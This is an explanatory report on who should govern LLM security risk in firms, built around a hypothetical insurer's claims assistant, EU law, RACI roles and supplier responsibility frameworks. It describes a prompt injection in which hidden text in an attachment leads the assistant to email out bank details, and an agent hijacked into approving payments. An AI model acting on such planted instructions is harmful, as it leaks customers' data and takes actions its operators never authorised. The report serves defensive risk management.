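# Governance of LLM security risk in organisations: accountability, standards and threat-landscape reporting

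## What LLM security risk is and what governing it involves

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to produce text, and the software around it can let it use tools, for example to search a database, open a file or send an email. LLM security risk is the possibility that someone exploits such a system, or that it malfunctions, causing a data leak or an action the organisation did not authorise. Governing this risk means deciding who is accountable for the system, which threats to prepare for, which protective measures to require and how to check that they work.

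Much of this is familiar IT security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, since AI systems run on software, hardware and networks as other IT systems do. But the six government agencies that wrote it together, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also warn that governance designed for human staff does not always work for software that acts by itself.

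### An insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical case, an insurer buys a claims assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a model that a third company trains and serves. A driver emails the insurer about a dented door and attaches a garage's estimate. The assistant reads both, finds the policy and any earlier claims in the claims database, writes a summary and a recommendation into the claim file, and replies to the driver or asks for a missing document. A human claims handler then reads the summary and decides whether to pay.

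| Part | Who runs it | What it holds or does |
|---|---|---|
| Claims mailbox | The insurer | Emails and attachments from anyone who knows the address |
| Claims database | The insurer | Policies, bank details, medical reports, past claims |
| Assistant application | The software vendor | Standing instructions to the model, the handlers' screen, logs |
| Connectors | The vendor, using some components from other firms | Reading and sending email, looking up and editing claim records |
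| Model | The model company | Receives text from the application and returns text |

The insurer is the deploying firm, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The vendor is the application provider, which builds and sells the product around the model, and the company whose model it uses is the model provider. A connector is software that lets an LLM system read from or act in another system.

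The model can reach the mailbox and the database only through the application. For each email, the application combines the vendor's standing instructions, the email and any records the connectors have fetched into one text, and sends it to the model provider. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for example to look up a policy number. The application carries out the request through a connector, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The assistant counts as an agent because it takes actions through tools and has some freedom to choose the steps.

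### What can go wrong

Suppose the garage's estimate contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to search the mailbox for bank details and email them to an outside address. The handler can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with everything else and may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which an LLM follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to process, against its operator's wishes. The sender needs only the address of the claims mailbox, not a password or access to the insurer's network. Prompt injection tops the current list of LLM risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

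Revealing the bank details in that example would be a disclosure of sensitive data, which means confidential information leaving through an unauthorised channel. Injection is one cause. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also warns of staff pasting confidential material into prompts, which requires no attacker. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains that when a product serves several customers, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents even if the login controls work. A vendor that runs its claims assistant for five insurers on one installation has this problem, and none of the insurers can see it from their own side.

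The damage a bad output can cause depends on what the system can do. Excessive agency means more permissions, tools or freedom to act than the task needs, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to three causes. In the claims assistant, excessive functionality would be an email connector that can also delete messages, which no claim requires. Excessive permissions would be a database account that can edit every table when the assistant writes to only one. Excessive autonomy would be sending emails to any address without a handler checking them first. OWASP's definition covers these weaknesses whatever caused the model to go wrong, so it includes a muddled answer to an honest email, which can do the same harm as an attack.

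The remaining danger is a compromised supplier. Besides code, SC Media lists third-party models, training data, adapters (add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) and the model's stored files as parts of an LLM product's supply chain, and attackers can tamper with any of them. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the insurer's. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and plugs in another firm's scheduling component without reviewing what it may access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permission checks it made at start-up, the attacker can reach account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and from there moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

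### How the assistant differs from ordinary software

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an attack security teams already know. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's form input directly into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program fixes the command first and passes the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database can never interpret it as a command.

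In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because LLMs have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A model receives all its input as a single sequence of text and uses it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, label outside text, or scan incoming text for attacks. These measures help, but they add a distinction that the model does not make itself. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come, basing the argument on how models work rather than on measured rates of attack.

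A filter therefore makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops 99 in 100 malicious emails and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 differently worded versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. By contrast, no number of attempts will succeed against a correctly written parameterised query. David C warns in particular against filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

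David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable". A blunt way to estimate damage is therefore to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and ask what the worst outcome would be. The insurer would ask what a stranger could do with the assistant's login to the claims database.

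The assistant has such a login because the insurer delegated authority to it. Delegation means that a person or system gives another system authority to act. Ordinary software also acts on delegated authority, but its code fixes in advance how it will use that authority. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly based on text that outsiders wrote, while the database it connects to checks only whether the account has permission. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hypothetical cases, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviewed that access only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted account took every action.

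One remedy David C cites is that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule is simple but awkward for the insurer, because a stranger who emails the claims address has no right to search the claims database, yet the assistant's whole job is to search it in response to such emails. The insurer could partly apply the rule by using ordinary code, outside the model, to restrict each search to claims that belong to the sender's verified address. The assistant could then no longer compare a claim with similar ones from other customers, which a fraud team might want it to do.

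The model can also change while the product is in use. The vendor's application names a model in every request, and that name may refer to a fixed version or to whichever version the model provider currently offers under it. Providers also retire fixed versions. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* relays an early form of this worry, that a firm might build on an LLM that no longer exists a few years later. A replacement under the same name is harder to notice than a withdrawal. Cloud software has long changed while customers were using it, but a vendor that alters a payment form can identify the lines of code it changed and test them. A new model version may respond differently to any input, so the insurer cannot learn from a list of changes whether a hidden instruction that the old version ignored now works.

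Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI behaviour is harder to predict than that of other computer systems and that AI vulnerabilities are harder to find, verify and document. A security test of the claims assistant is evidence about the model version running that day. If the insurer's contract does not require the vendor to announce a change of model, the insurer may not know that the test results are out of date.

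### Who carries the risk that remains

In risk management, a risk is a possible harm, which an organisation weighs by how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the insurer, one risk is that a malicious email leads the assistant to send a claimant's medical report to an outsider. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The insurer might have the connector refuse any address not in the claim file, which makes this harm much less likely. It might also require a handler to approve every email with an attachment.

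Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. With both of those controls working, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant write a false summary, and a busy handler could believe it. David C wants security teams and risk owners to understand that prompt injection will always leave some residual risk, which no product can remove. If the organisation cannot tolerate that risk, the task may be a poor use for an LLM.

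That judgement falls to the risk owner, the named person with authority to accept, reduce or refuse a particular risk, perhaps the insurer's head of claims. Being accountable means answering for the outcome, and only one named party is accountable. Several parties may share responsibility, which means doing the work. For example, the vendor maintains the connector, the insurer's security team reads the logs, and the handlers check the emails. Firms easily confuse the two, and then everyone has a task but nobody has to answer when the medical report goes astray. The assistant cannot be the accountable party. In a post republished by New Business, the NCSC insists that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences.

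### Attacks on LLM systems and attacks that use them

Reports on "AI threats" often mix attacks on LLM systems with attacks that use LLMs. The hidden line in the garage's estimate is an attack on the insurer's LLM system. A criminal might instead use an LLM to write a flawless email in the finance director's name, asking a clerk to change a supplier's bank details. That attack would work just as well against an insurer that had never bought an AI product.

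Megas and colleagues separate the protection of an organisation's own AI systems, which they call "Secure", from resistance to AI-enabled attacks, which they call "Thwart". Under "Thwart" they discuss personalised phishing, faked audio and video, malware that evades detection, and agents that carry out successive stages of a break-in. They say these attacks differ from others mainly in speed, scale and ease. A separate notice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes attackers who build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop tools.

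The distinction determines who should act. Narrowing the claims assistant's permissions does not protect the clerk who receives the forged email. The clerk needs a rule about confirming bank details by telephone. The distinction also affects how a board should read statistics, since a sharp rise in "AI-related attacks" may consist almost entirely of better phishing and be little evidence of whether the claims assistant is safe. The categories sometimes overlap. An attacker can use an LLM to write the 300 versions of a malicious email, and according to the draft, knowledge of attackers' methods is expected to inform how firms protect their own systems.

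### The decisions the firm faces

The insurer should first ask whether this task suits an agent. In the Australian guidance, six agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simplifying or dropping a process would serve them better. A claims assistant that reads medical reports and bank details is, on its face, not limited to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The insurer can narrow the job, for instance to sorting incoming mail without access to the database, or go ahead and record who accepted the departure from the advice and why.

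If the insurer goes ahead, it has to name the people responsible before it connects anything. According to the NCSC post, before an agent touches real data, an organisation should settle who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The insurer must then agree with the vendor, and through the vendor with the model provider, which of them does what. Next, it works out which current threats apply to this mailbox, this database and these connectors. Standards and control catalogues (structured lists of controls from which an organisation selects) help it choose its controls, and the risk owner accepts or refuses the remaining risk.

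The insurer also needs evidence that the controls exist and work, and only its suppliers can provide some of that evidence. It needs a plan for when a control fails, including whom to tell. A new model version, an extra connector or a wider permission can invalidate any of these decisions, so the insurer has to decide in advance which changes will require another review of the assistant.

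## Assigning responsibility inside a firm

Before the claims assistant starts reading email, the insurer has to settle who makes decisions about it, who does the work and who answers for the result. A large firm assigns these responsibilities from the board down to the engineers who configure the connectors, and internal auditors outside the chain of command check the arrangement. For an insurer in the EU, the law determines who is responsible at the top. The firm can choose how to assign responsibility below that level, and practitioners disagree about who should own the risk.

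### The board and its legal duties

The board decides how much risk the insurer will take, gives someone the authority and money to stay within that limit, and questions the reports it receives, since it cannot review every permission the assistant holds. For example, it might decide that no AI system may send medical data outside the firm without a person's approval. The head of claims could not then waive that rule to clear a backlog.

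The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, makes much of this a legal duty. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for the risk from the firm's information and communication technology (ICT). This is accountability as the term is used here, since other people may do the work. The management body must set clear roles, fix the firm's tolerance for ICT risk, allocate a budget and approve the audit plans. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. They also need reporting channels that inform them of material changes planned by ICT suppliers. If the vendor intends to move the claims assistant to a very different model, the firm may have to tell the board.

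*Digital operational resilience starts at the top*, a commentary from the Florence School of Banking and Finance, describes Article 5 as a deep change, though boards already had some responsibility in this area. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Management Body Requirements*, reads "management body" as the board rather than the executive committee. The act's definition is wider and includes "the equivalent persons who effectively run the entity", so the duty may also apply to an insurer's top executives. Few-Wiegratz adds that authorities may penalise individual members under Article 50(5), under conditions set by national law.

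The EU's NIS2 Directive places similar duties on managers in other sectors. Its sector lists include banks and cloud providers but not insurers, so it is more likely to bind the insurer's suppliers than the insurer. Article 20, as printed in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires member states to ensure that management bodies approve their organisation's cyber security measures, oversee them and "can be held liable" for infringements. Managers must also take training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for members of management bodies, but a directive works through national law, so the liability rules can differ between countries. Article 32 lets authorities inspect the most important organisations, order audits, appoint a monitoring officer and seek fines.

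### From the chief executive to internal audit

The chief executive assigns specific jobs to enforce the board's limit. For the claims assistant, that means appointing a risk owner, giving that person a budget and settling the dispute when the claims department wants wider database access and the security team wants less. DORA also requires all but the smallest financial firms either to create a role that monitors contracts with ICT suppliers or to have a senior manager oversee the risk from those contracts.

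The business risk owner here is the head of claims. Whoever holds this role needs the power to pay for a control or stop using the assistant. If the role goes to a project manager who can do neither, someone else will make the real decision without recording it.

The chief information security officer (CISO) runs the firm's security programme. The CISO's staff work out what an attacker could do through the assistant, set minimum rules for its access, watch the logs and lead the response to an attack. Engineering configures the connectors and the database account and builds a way to cut them off. Engineers are often the only people who know what the assistant can actually reach, so the firm should require them to report any difference from what the approval form lists.

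Legal staff establish which rules apply to medical reports and bank details. Procurement negotiates what the vendor must disclose, such as a change of model, and should do this before the insurer signs the contract, because afterwards the insurer has much less bargaining power. Technology leaders may not think of these colleagues early enough. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion. Only 11% named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives.

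Internal audit checks whether the others did what they were supposed to do, and reports to the board.

### The three lines model

Many firms organise these roles by the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose current version (IIA, 2020) updates the older "three lines of defense". First-line roles deliver the firm's products and services and manage the risks of doing so. Second-line roles advise on risk management, monitor it and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance, meaning evidence that controls exist and work.

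The claims department is in the first line. So are the engineers who run the connectors, because the IIA includes support functions in that line. The CISO's staff do second-line work when they set access rules or test whether a hidden instruction gets through. Internal audit later checks whether those tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results.

The lines are roles, not departments, and they all operate at the same time. One team can have roles in two lines. If the CISO's staff also run the filter that scans incoming email, they are doing first-line work, and someone else should judge whether the filter is good enough. Managing the risk remains a first-line job, however many specialists advise the head of claims. The IIA adds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, even if they report directly to the board.

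Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of management decisions and by declining to give assurance on work they recently managed. An insurer that asks its auditors to design the approval process for AI systems will therefore need someone else to audit that process. Under DORA, financial firms must keep risk management, control and internal audit suitably separate, but they may use the three lines model or another internal model to do so.

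### A RACI table for the claims assistant

The three lines model sorts roles but does not settle individual decisions. Firms often use a RACI table for that, with letters for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people may be responsible in a row, but only one is accountable. Consulted people give their views beforehand, while informed people hear about the decision afterwards. The insurer might fill in the table like this:

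| Decision | Board | Chief executive | Head of claims | CISO | Engineering | Legal | Procurement | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the assistant's use | I | A | R | C | C | C | C | I |
| Grant database access | – | – | A | C | R | C | – | I |
| Accept the residual risk | I | C | A | R | C | C | – | I |
| Switch it off | I | I | I | A | R | I | I | I |
| Notify a breach | I | C | C | R | C | A | C | I |

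The chief executive is accountable for approving the assistant because its use commits several departments, but the head of claims has to make the case for it. The head of claims is accountable for database access because they are in charge of the claims data, and engineers create the account. RACI has no letter for a veto, so if the insurer wants the CISO to be able to refuse an excessive permission, it has to write that rule separately from the table.

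The CISO's staff prepare the residual risk assessment, and the head of claims signs it. That signature is valid only if the assessed risk is within the limit the board has set. Above that limit, the chief executive or the board decides. The insurer needs to put the limit in writing.

Switching the assistant off is the one decision the CISO should make without consulting anyone. If the assistant is emailing bank details to strangers, it should not keep running while the CISO looks for the head of claims. The CISO needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and the engineers need a shutdown method they have practised, such as revoking the connectors' credentials. The head of claims decides whether to switch the assistant back on, once the CISO has reported on the cause.

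The head of legal is accountable for breach notification because the law sets who must be notified and by when. The CISO's staff establish what data left the firm, and procurement obtains the vendor's account of events.

Firms may need to revisit these decisions when their systems change. DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to assess the risk at each major change to their systems or to the processes that affect them. Adding a new connector might mean revisiting the decisions in the first three rows at once.

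### Who should own the risk

The table assigns the residual risk to the head of claims, but this choice is contested. Christiansen (2025), in *Navigating the GenAI frontier*, argues for the CISO instead, because security staff already deal with data leaks and manipulated systems, and the CISO already works with legal, compliance and the business units. Christiansen sees a weakness in each of the other candidates. For instance, chief legal and risk officers usually lack the technical knowledge, and chief technology officers concentrate on new products.

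Christiansen, the security chief of the security vendor Netskope, concedes that CISOs have not traditionally approved business cases or monitored for bias. The concession about business cases is serious because a CISO can estimate how likely the assistant is to leak a medical report, but has no special insight into whether settling claims two days sooner is worth that risk. A CISO who owns the risk may refuse too much, since the security team gets none of the benefit. They would also be relying on their own office's assessment when deciding whether to accept the risk.

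Deloitte favours making the business accountable. It recommends that every significant AI use have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with one accountable owner for the outcome. The CISO coordinates and sets security controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". The best argument for this arrangement is that the claims department benefits from the assistant, can change its own processes and can stop using the assistant. But that benefit can also distort how the department treats risk. If the insurer judges its head of claims on speed and cost, that person has a strong incentive to play down a rare leak whose victims are claimants. They may also sign an assessment they do not understand.

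A chief AI officer would oversee all of the firm's AI systems. The claims department deals with only one assistant, but this officer might notice that claims, marketing and personnel all depend on the same model provider. The officer could also keep a single inventory and apply the same rules everywhere, but would run neither the claims department nor the security team. If the firm measures the officer's success by how widely it adopts AI, Christiansen's complaint that chief technology officers' focus on innovation leaves gaps in privacy and security applies to this role too.

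Committees already have a share in many of these decisions. According to Deloitte, business units, technology leaders and governance councils now share decision rights, and many leaders expect that to continue. Pooling knowledge makes sense at the insurer because no one person there understands medical privacy law, database permissions and claims handling equally well. But if a medical report leaks, each committee member can point to the others' votes. Committees can also be slow, and staff may not wait for them.

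The business unit is the strongest candidate to take responsibility for the claims assistant, because only it can weigh the assistant's benefit and choose to give it up. This conclusion is based on incentives and authority, not on measured breach rates. It also depends on two safeguards outside the control of the head of claims, namely the board's limit and the CISO's power to switch the assistant off. A committee can still be useful as a body the head of claims must consult.

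### Whether CISOs take the blame without the authority

TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports a common worry that, without a clear owner for AI risk, CISOs could take the blame for incidents they lack the authority to prevent.

Some evidence supports the claim about authority. In one of the 44 in-depth interviews for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a respondent at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business recalled pointing out that a new customer-records system did not support multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password). The business adopted it anyway. A security chief at a Japanese financial group told Deloitte that in many organisations nobody has clearly defined how much cyber risk is acceptable. A CISO in such a firm has no agreed limit to cite when objecting.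 These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

The best-known case about blame involves SolarWinds, a US software vendor hit by a large cyberattack in 2020. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection law, sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown. This was the first time the SEC had alleged that a CISO broke securities law in connection with a company's cyber security, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024).

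A federal court in New York dismissed most of the case in July 2024, letting the SEC continue only over the Security Statement, a public description of SolarWinds' security practices from before the attack. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the court held that the SEC had adequately alleged the required state of mind on Brown's part. The court also let the SEC pursue a claim that Brown had helped to spread the statement, but rejected the argument that the rules on internal accounting controls extend to cyber security controls. At that stage a court asks whether the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law, so the court did not find that Brown had misled anyone.

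The two sides reported a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025. On 20 November they agreed to dismiss the whole case with prejudice, which prevents the SEC from suing again over the same conduct. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not address what may have changed between those dates. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) calls the decision an exercise of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) left each side to pay its own costs.

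The case shows that a security chief can spend two years as a personal defendant. It is weaker evidence for the scapegoat claim, because the surviving allegations concerned what Brown had said and promoted rather than a failure to stop an attack he had no power to stop. EU law also counts against the claim, since DORA and NIS2 place the duty on management bodies. The insurer's CISO still has reason to keep a written record of warnings and who overruled them, and to refuse to endorse public claims about the assistant that the test results do not support.

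### What UK firms have in place

The survey also shows how many UK businesses have assigned these responsibilities. The research company Ipsos conducted it for the UK government, surveying 2,112 businesses by telephone and online between August and December 2025. Ipsos selected the businesses at random, excluding sole traders and businesses with no IT, and weighted the answers by size, sector and region to represent UK businesses. Results for all businesses have a margin of error of at most 2.6 percentage points.

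About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 21% of all businesses had adopted any AI tools, compared with 45% of large ones. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, or roughly 7% of all businesses. Another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

The 24% figure also covers businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, so it does not show that three quarters of the businesses using AI had no safeguards. But some of the practices counted might be weak, such as a short rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot. The fieldwork is also a year old, and adoption has probably grown since.

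The share of all businesses with a board member explicitly responsible for cyber security rose from 27% to 31% in a year. It was 68% among large businesses and 54% in finance and insurance, though the finance and insurance figure comes from only 101 firms. Many small businesses have no formal board, which lowers the overall share. The question covered cyber security in general, so a board member with this responsibility may never have discussed an AI system. One interviewee at a small professional firm doubted that its leaders thought about security at all: "they just want to tell clients we are secure".

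### Unapproved use and agents without an owner

A RACI table covers only the systems a firm knows about. Employees also use unapproved AI tools, which security staff call shadow AI. A claims handler tired of waiting for the official assistant might paste a claimant's medical report into a personal chatbot account. The insurer may never find out, and it has no contract with the provider, no log of the data sent and no risk owner.

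Slow approval is one cause of shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes a report by the cloud provider AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of those organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. One executive's impression was that shadow AI is ten times the scale of the unapproved software that IT departments dealt with before. At Boston University, the chief information officer estimated that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some of them outside the systems the university provides.

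Faster decisions on low-risk uses might remove the handler's reason for using the chatbot, which a ban would not do. Markovic describes a classification tree that a data chief at the bank Bradesco built for proposed uses. It asks about personal data, whether the use runs live or in batches, and whether a human needs to be involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. With a similar tree, the insurer could quickly approve a tool that rewrites public web pages and keep its full review for anything that involves claim files.

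Agents can also lose their owners. Suppose a handler uses approved software to build an agent that copies repair estimates into a spreadsheet every night, and then moves to another department. The agent keeps running and its account keeps its access, but nobody is left to notice odd behaviour or ask whether the firm still needs it. If something goes wrong, the security team first has to find out what the agent is for and what will break if they stop it.

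The insurer can prevent much of this by refusing to issue an account to any agent without a named owner, and by letting the agent's access expire unless the owner renews it. When an owner leaves or changes jobs, the personnel process should include transferring the agent to a new owner or disabling it. Deloitte suggests tracking the percentage of agents with an assigned owner and the time it takes to revoke an agent's access. The percentage is easy to misread, because a firm that has found 40 agents and given each an owner will report 100% even if many others are running. The insurer therefore also needs to search its network and account logs for software that contacts model providers but is not in the inventory.

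## Dividing responsibility between the firm and its suppliers

A RACI table can assign tasks only to people who work for the insurer, so the insurer also has to agree with its suppliers on who does what. Many firms already have such agreements for cloud computing.

### From the cloud model to a longer chain

Under the cloud model of shared responsibility, the provider secures the resources it rents out and the customer secures what it puts on them. An insurer that keeps claim files in rented storage relies on the provider to protect the data centre, but decides who may open the files. The split depends on the service. A firm that rents a bare server has to patch the operating system, while a firm that buys a finished application does not. SiliconANGLE credits Amazon with teaching its customers this split, and argues that agents need a broader model because they spread authority across a chain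 of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

Suppose the claims assistant obeys the hidden instruction in the garage's estimate and emails out bank details. The estimate came in through the insurer's mailbox. The vendor's application combined it with the vendor's instructions, the model followed the hidden instruction, and a connector that another firm wrote sent the email. The database released the details because the insurer had given the assistant's account permission to read them. Each party could have made the leak less likely, and each can plausibly blame another.

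The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, describes a cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model (CoSAI, 2026). The description appears in the post that introduced CoSAI's own framework.

### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved in May, divides an AI system into five layers. They fit the claims assistant roughly as follows:

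| Layer | What it covers | Main party in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Regulation, policies, staff training | Insurer |
| AI Information | Data classification, access, unapproved AI tools | Insurer |
| AI Application | The product, its safeguards and its connectors | Vendor |
| AI Platform | The service that hosts and runs the model | Model provider |
| AI Model Provider | Training, documentation, known weaknesses | Model provider |

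The framework also defines eight roles, and one company can hold several. The insurer's claims handlers are users, while its head of claims and CISO belong to the governance role. The vendor is the application developer, and is also an agentic platform provider if it wrote the software that lets the model call tools. The remaining roles cover supplying data, training models, serving them to customers and running the underlying platform.

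The central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. To apply it, a firm breaks the system into smaller and smaller parts until it can name one party for each. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection attack that extracts personal data from a customer service chatbot. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from each other, and the application developer is accountable for the safeguards and data access controls. The deploying firm is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having an incident plan.

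This list is useful for an investigation, but it assigns each of the four failures to a different party and leaves nobody accountable for the leak as a whole. A claimant whose medical report has been leaked will want an answer from the insurer.

The framework also departs from its own rule in its summary table, which marks the customer's part of four of the five layers as "shared" for finished applications such as the claims assistant. The firm has to consult the detailed tables to find out who is accountable, and those tables have only five columns for the eight roles. The same product can also fall into different categories. The assistant is a finished application to the insurer, but the vendor built it on a model platform, so the vendor is a platform customer with more duties.

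### The AI Controls Matrix and its extension for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation, starts from individual controls instead of layers. The current version of its control catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, has 247 objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It assigns these to five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, a firm that links models and tools into a service), application provider and AI customer. *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the previous version, notes that some controls belong to one role and others are shared.

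The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidance for each role. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) excuse customers from hardening the model against attacks, because they don't train it and can't access its files. Many other controls carry the same instructions for "all actors". The AI Controls Matrix has no general rule that one party must be accountable, but one of its controls tells organisations to document who owns each of the others. The insurer and the vendor therefore have to decide between themselves who owns each control.

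In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) extended the matrix to agents in its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*. CSA observes that the matrix was designed for general AI services, not for systems that delegate to sub-agents, keep a memory and use tools across organisations. The new model maps the matrix's ownership assignments onto a ten-layer agent architecture. It also introduces an "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", and sets out how accountability runs through a chain of sub-agents.

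CoSAI takes nearly the opposite approach. It grades agents from level 0, where they only provide information, to level 5, where they make decisions across several domains and people review them only afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, accountability shifts to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares it with the agentic platform provider, despite the rule against sharing. The deploying firm stays accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the means of stopping it. If the claims assistant sends routine replies and staff see only the exceptions, it is at level 4 for that task.

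CoSAI's approach is a sensible way to divide costs between companies, since a vendor that sells a more independent agent controls more of what happens. But it is a poor guide to who answers to claimants and regulators. The insurer should assume that it answers to them as the Agent Owner, because EU law will treat it much like one.

### Four activities in both schemes

The two schemes agree that the vendor builds the safeguards and the insurer decides what the assistant is for. They differ more on particular activities:

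| Activity | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | Left for the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs | Vendor accountable for input validation, model provider for content filtering | Vendor filters, insurer checks the filter | Who covers emails and attachments |
| Limiting permissions | Insurer accountable for access management, vendor for data connections | Every party sets limits | Who approves each permission |
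| Keeping logs | Vendor supplies records of the agent's actions, insurer sets retention | Every party logs, insurer records data it sends | Who holds the full text, and for how long |
| Retesting after a model update | Model provider documents versions, nobody named for retesting | Vendor tests, insurer validates and approves | Whether the insurer can delay an update |

CoSAI has a separate table that assigns accountability for filtering each kind of text that reaches a model. In a finished application, the customer is accountable for user input and the application developer for documents the system retrieves. The garage's estimate could be either. The insurer is accountable for filtering it if the driver counts as a user, but the vendor is accountable if the assistant retrieved it from the mailbox.

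The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has a different gap. It tells vendors to filter prompts and limit the rate of requests at the user interface, but the estimate never passes through the handlers' screen. Vendors must also validate input from every source, which does cover email. Another control calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" instructions from data, such as marker text around each. These markers can help but, as David C's argument implies, they don't guarantee that the model will tell the two apart. The contract should make the vendor accountable for filtering everything the application passes to the model, including attachments.

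**Limiting permissions.** CoSAI makes the deploying firm accountable for identity and access management and the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections. The assistant's database account involves both, so a sensible split is for the vendor to state the least access each connector needs and for the insurer to create the account and refuse any further access. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that every AI account have a designated owner. It also applies its rule of least access to all parties, so the vendor is still responsible for a connector that deletes emails, even if the insurer could have blocked it.

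**Keeping logs.** CoSAI lists what an agent's records should contain, including each tool call with its parameters, human overrides and attempts to cross a boundary. CSA wants logs of the full content of every input and output, along with the model version, but it also wants firms to scrub sensitive data from logs. These aims conflict for the claims assistant, because an investigator needs to know exactly which medical report left the firm, but a log that contains the report could also leak it. The insurer could have the vendor log claim numbers and document identifiers, and keep the full text in its own restricted store for a fixed period. If only the vendor has the records, the insurer must rely on the vendor for evidence in any legal dispute between them.

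CoSAI says its framework should resolve confusion over who validates model changes, but its responsibility tables have no row for this. CSA, which is much clearer, says the vendor should get the customer's explicit approval before any change that materially affects the customer's environment. The customer should review changes of model version, see the test results and keep its own validation procedure. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* warns that a supplier's changes to a model can undermine earlier testing if the user has no version control or notice of the changes.

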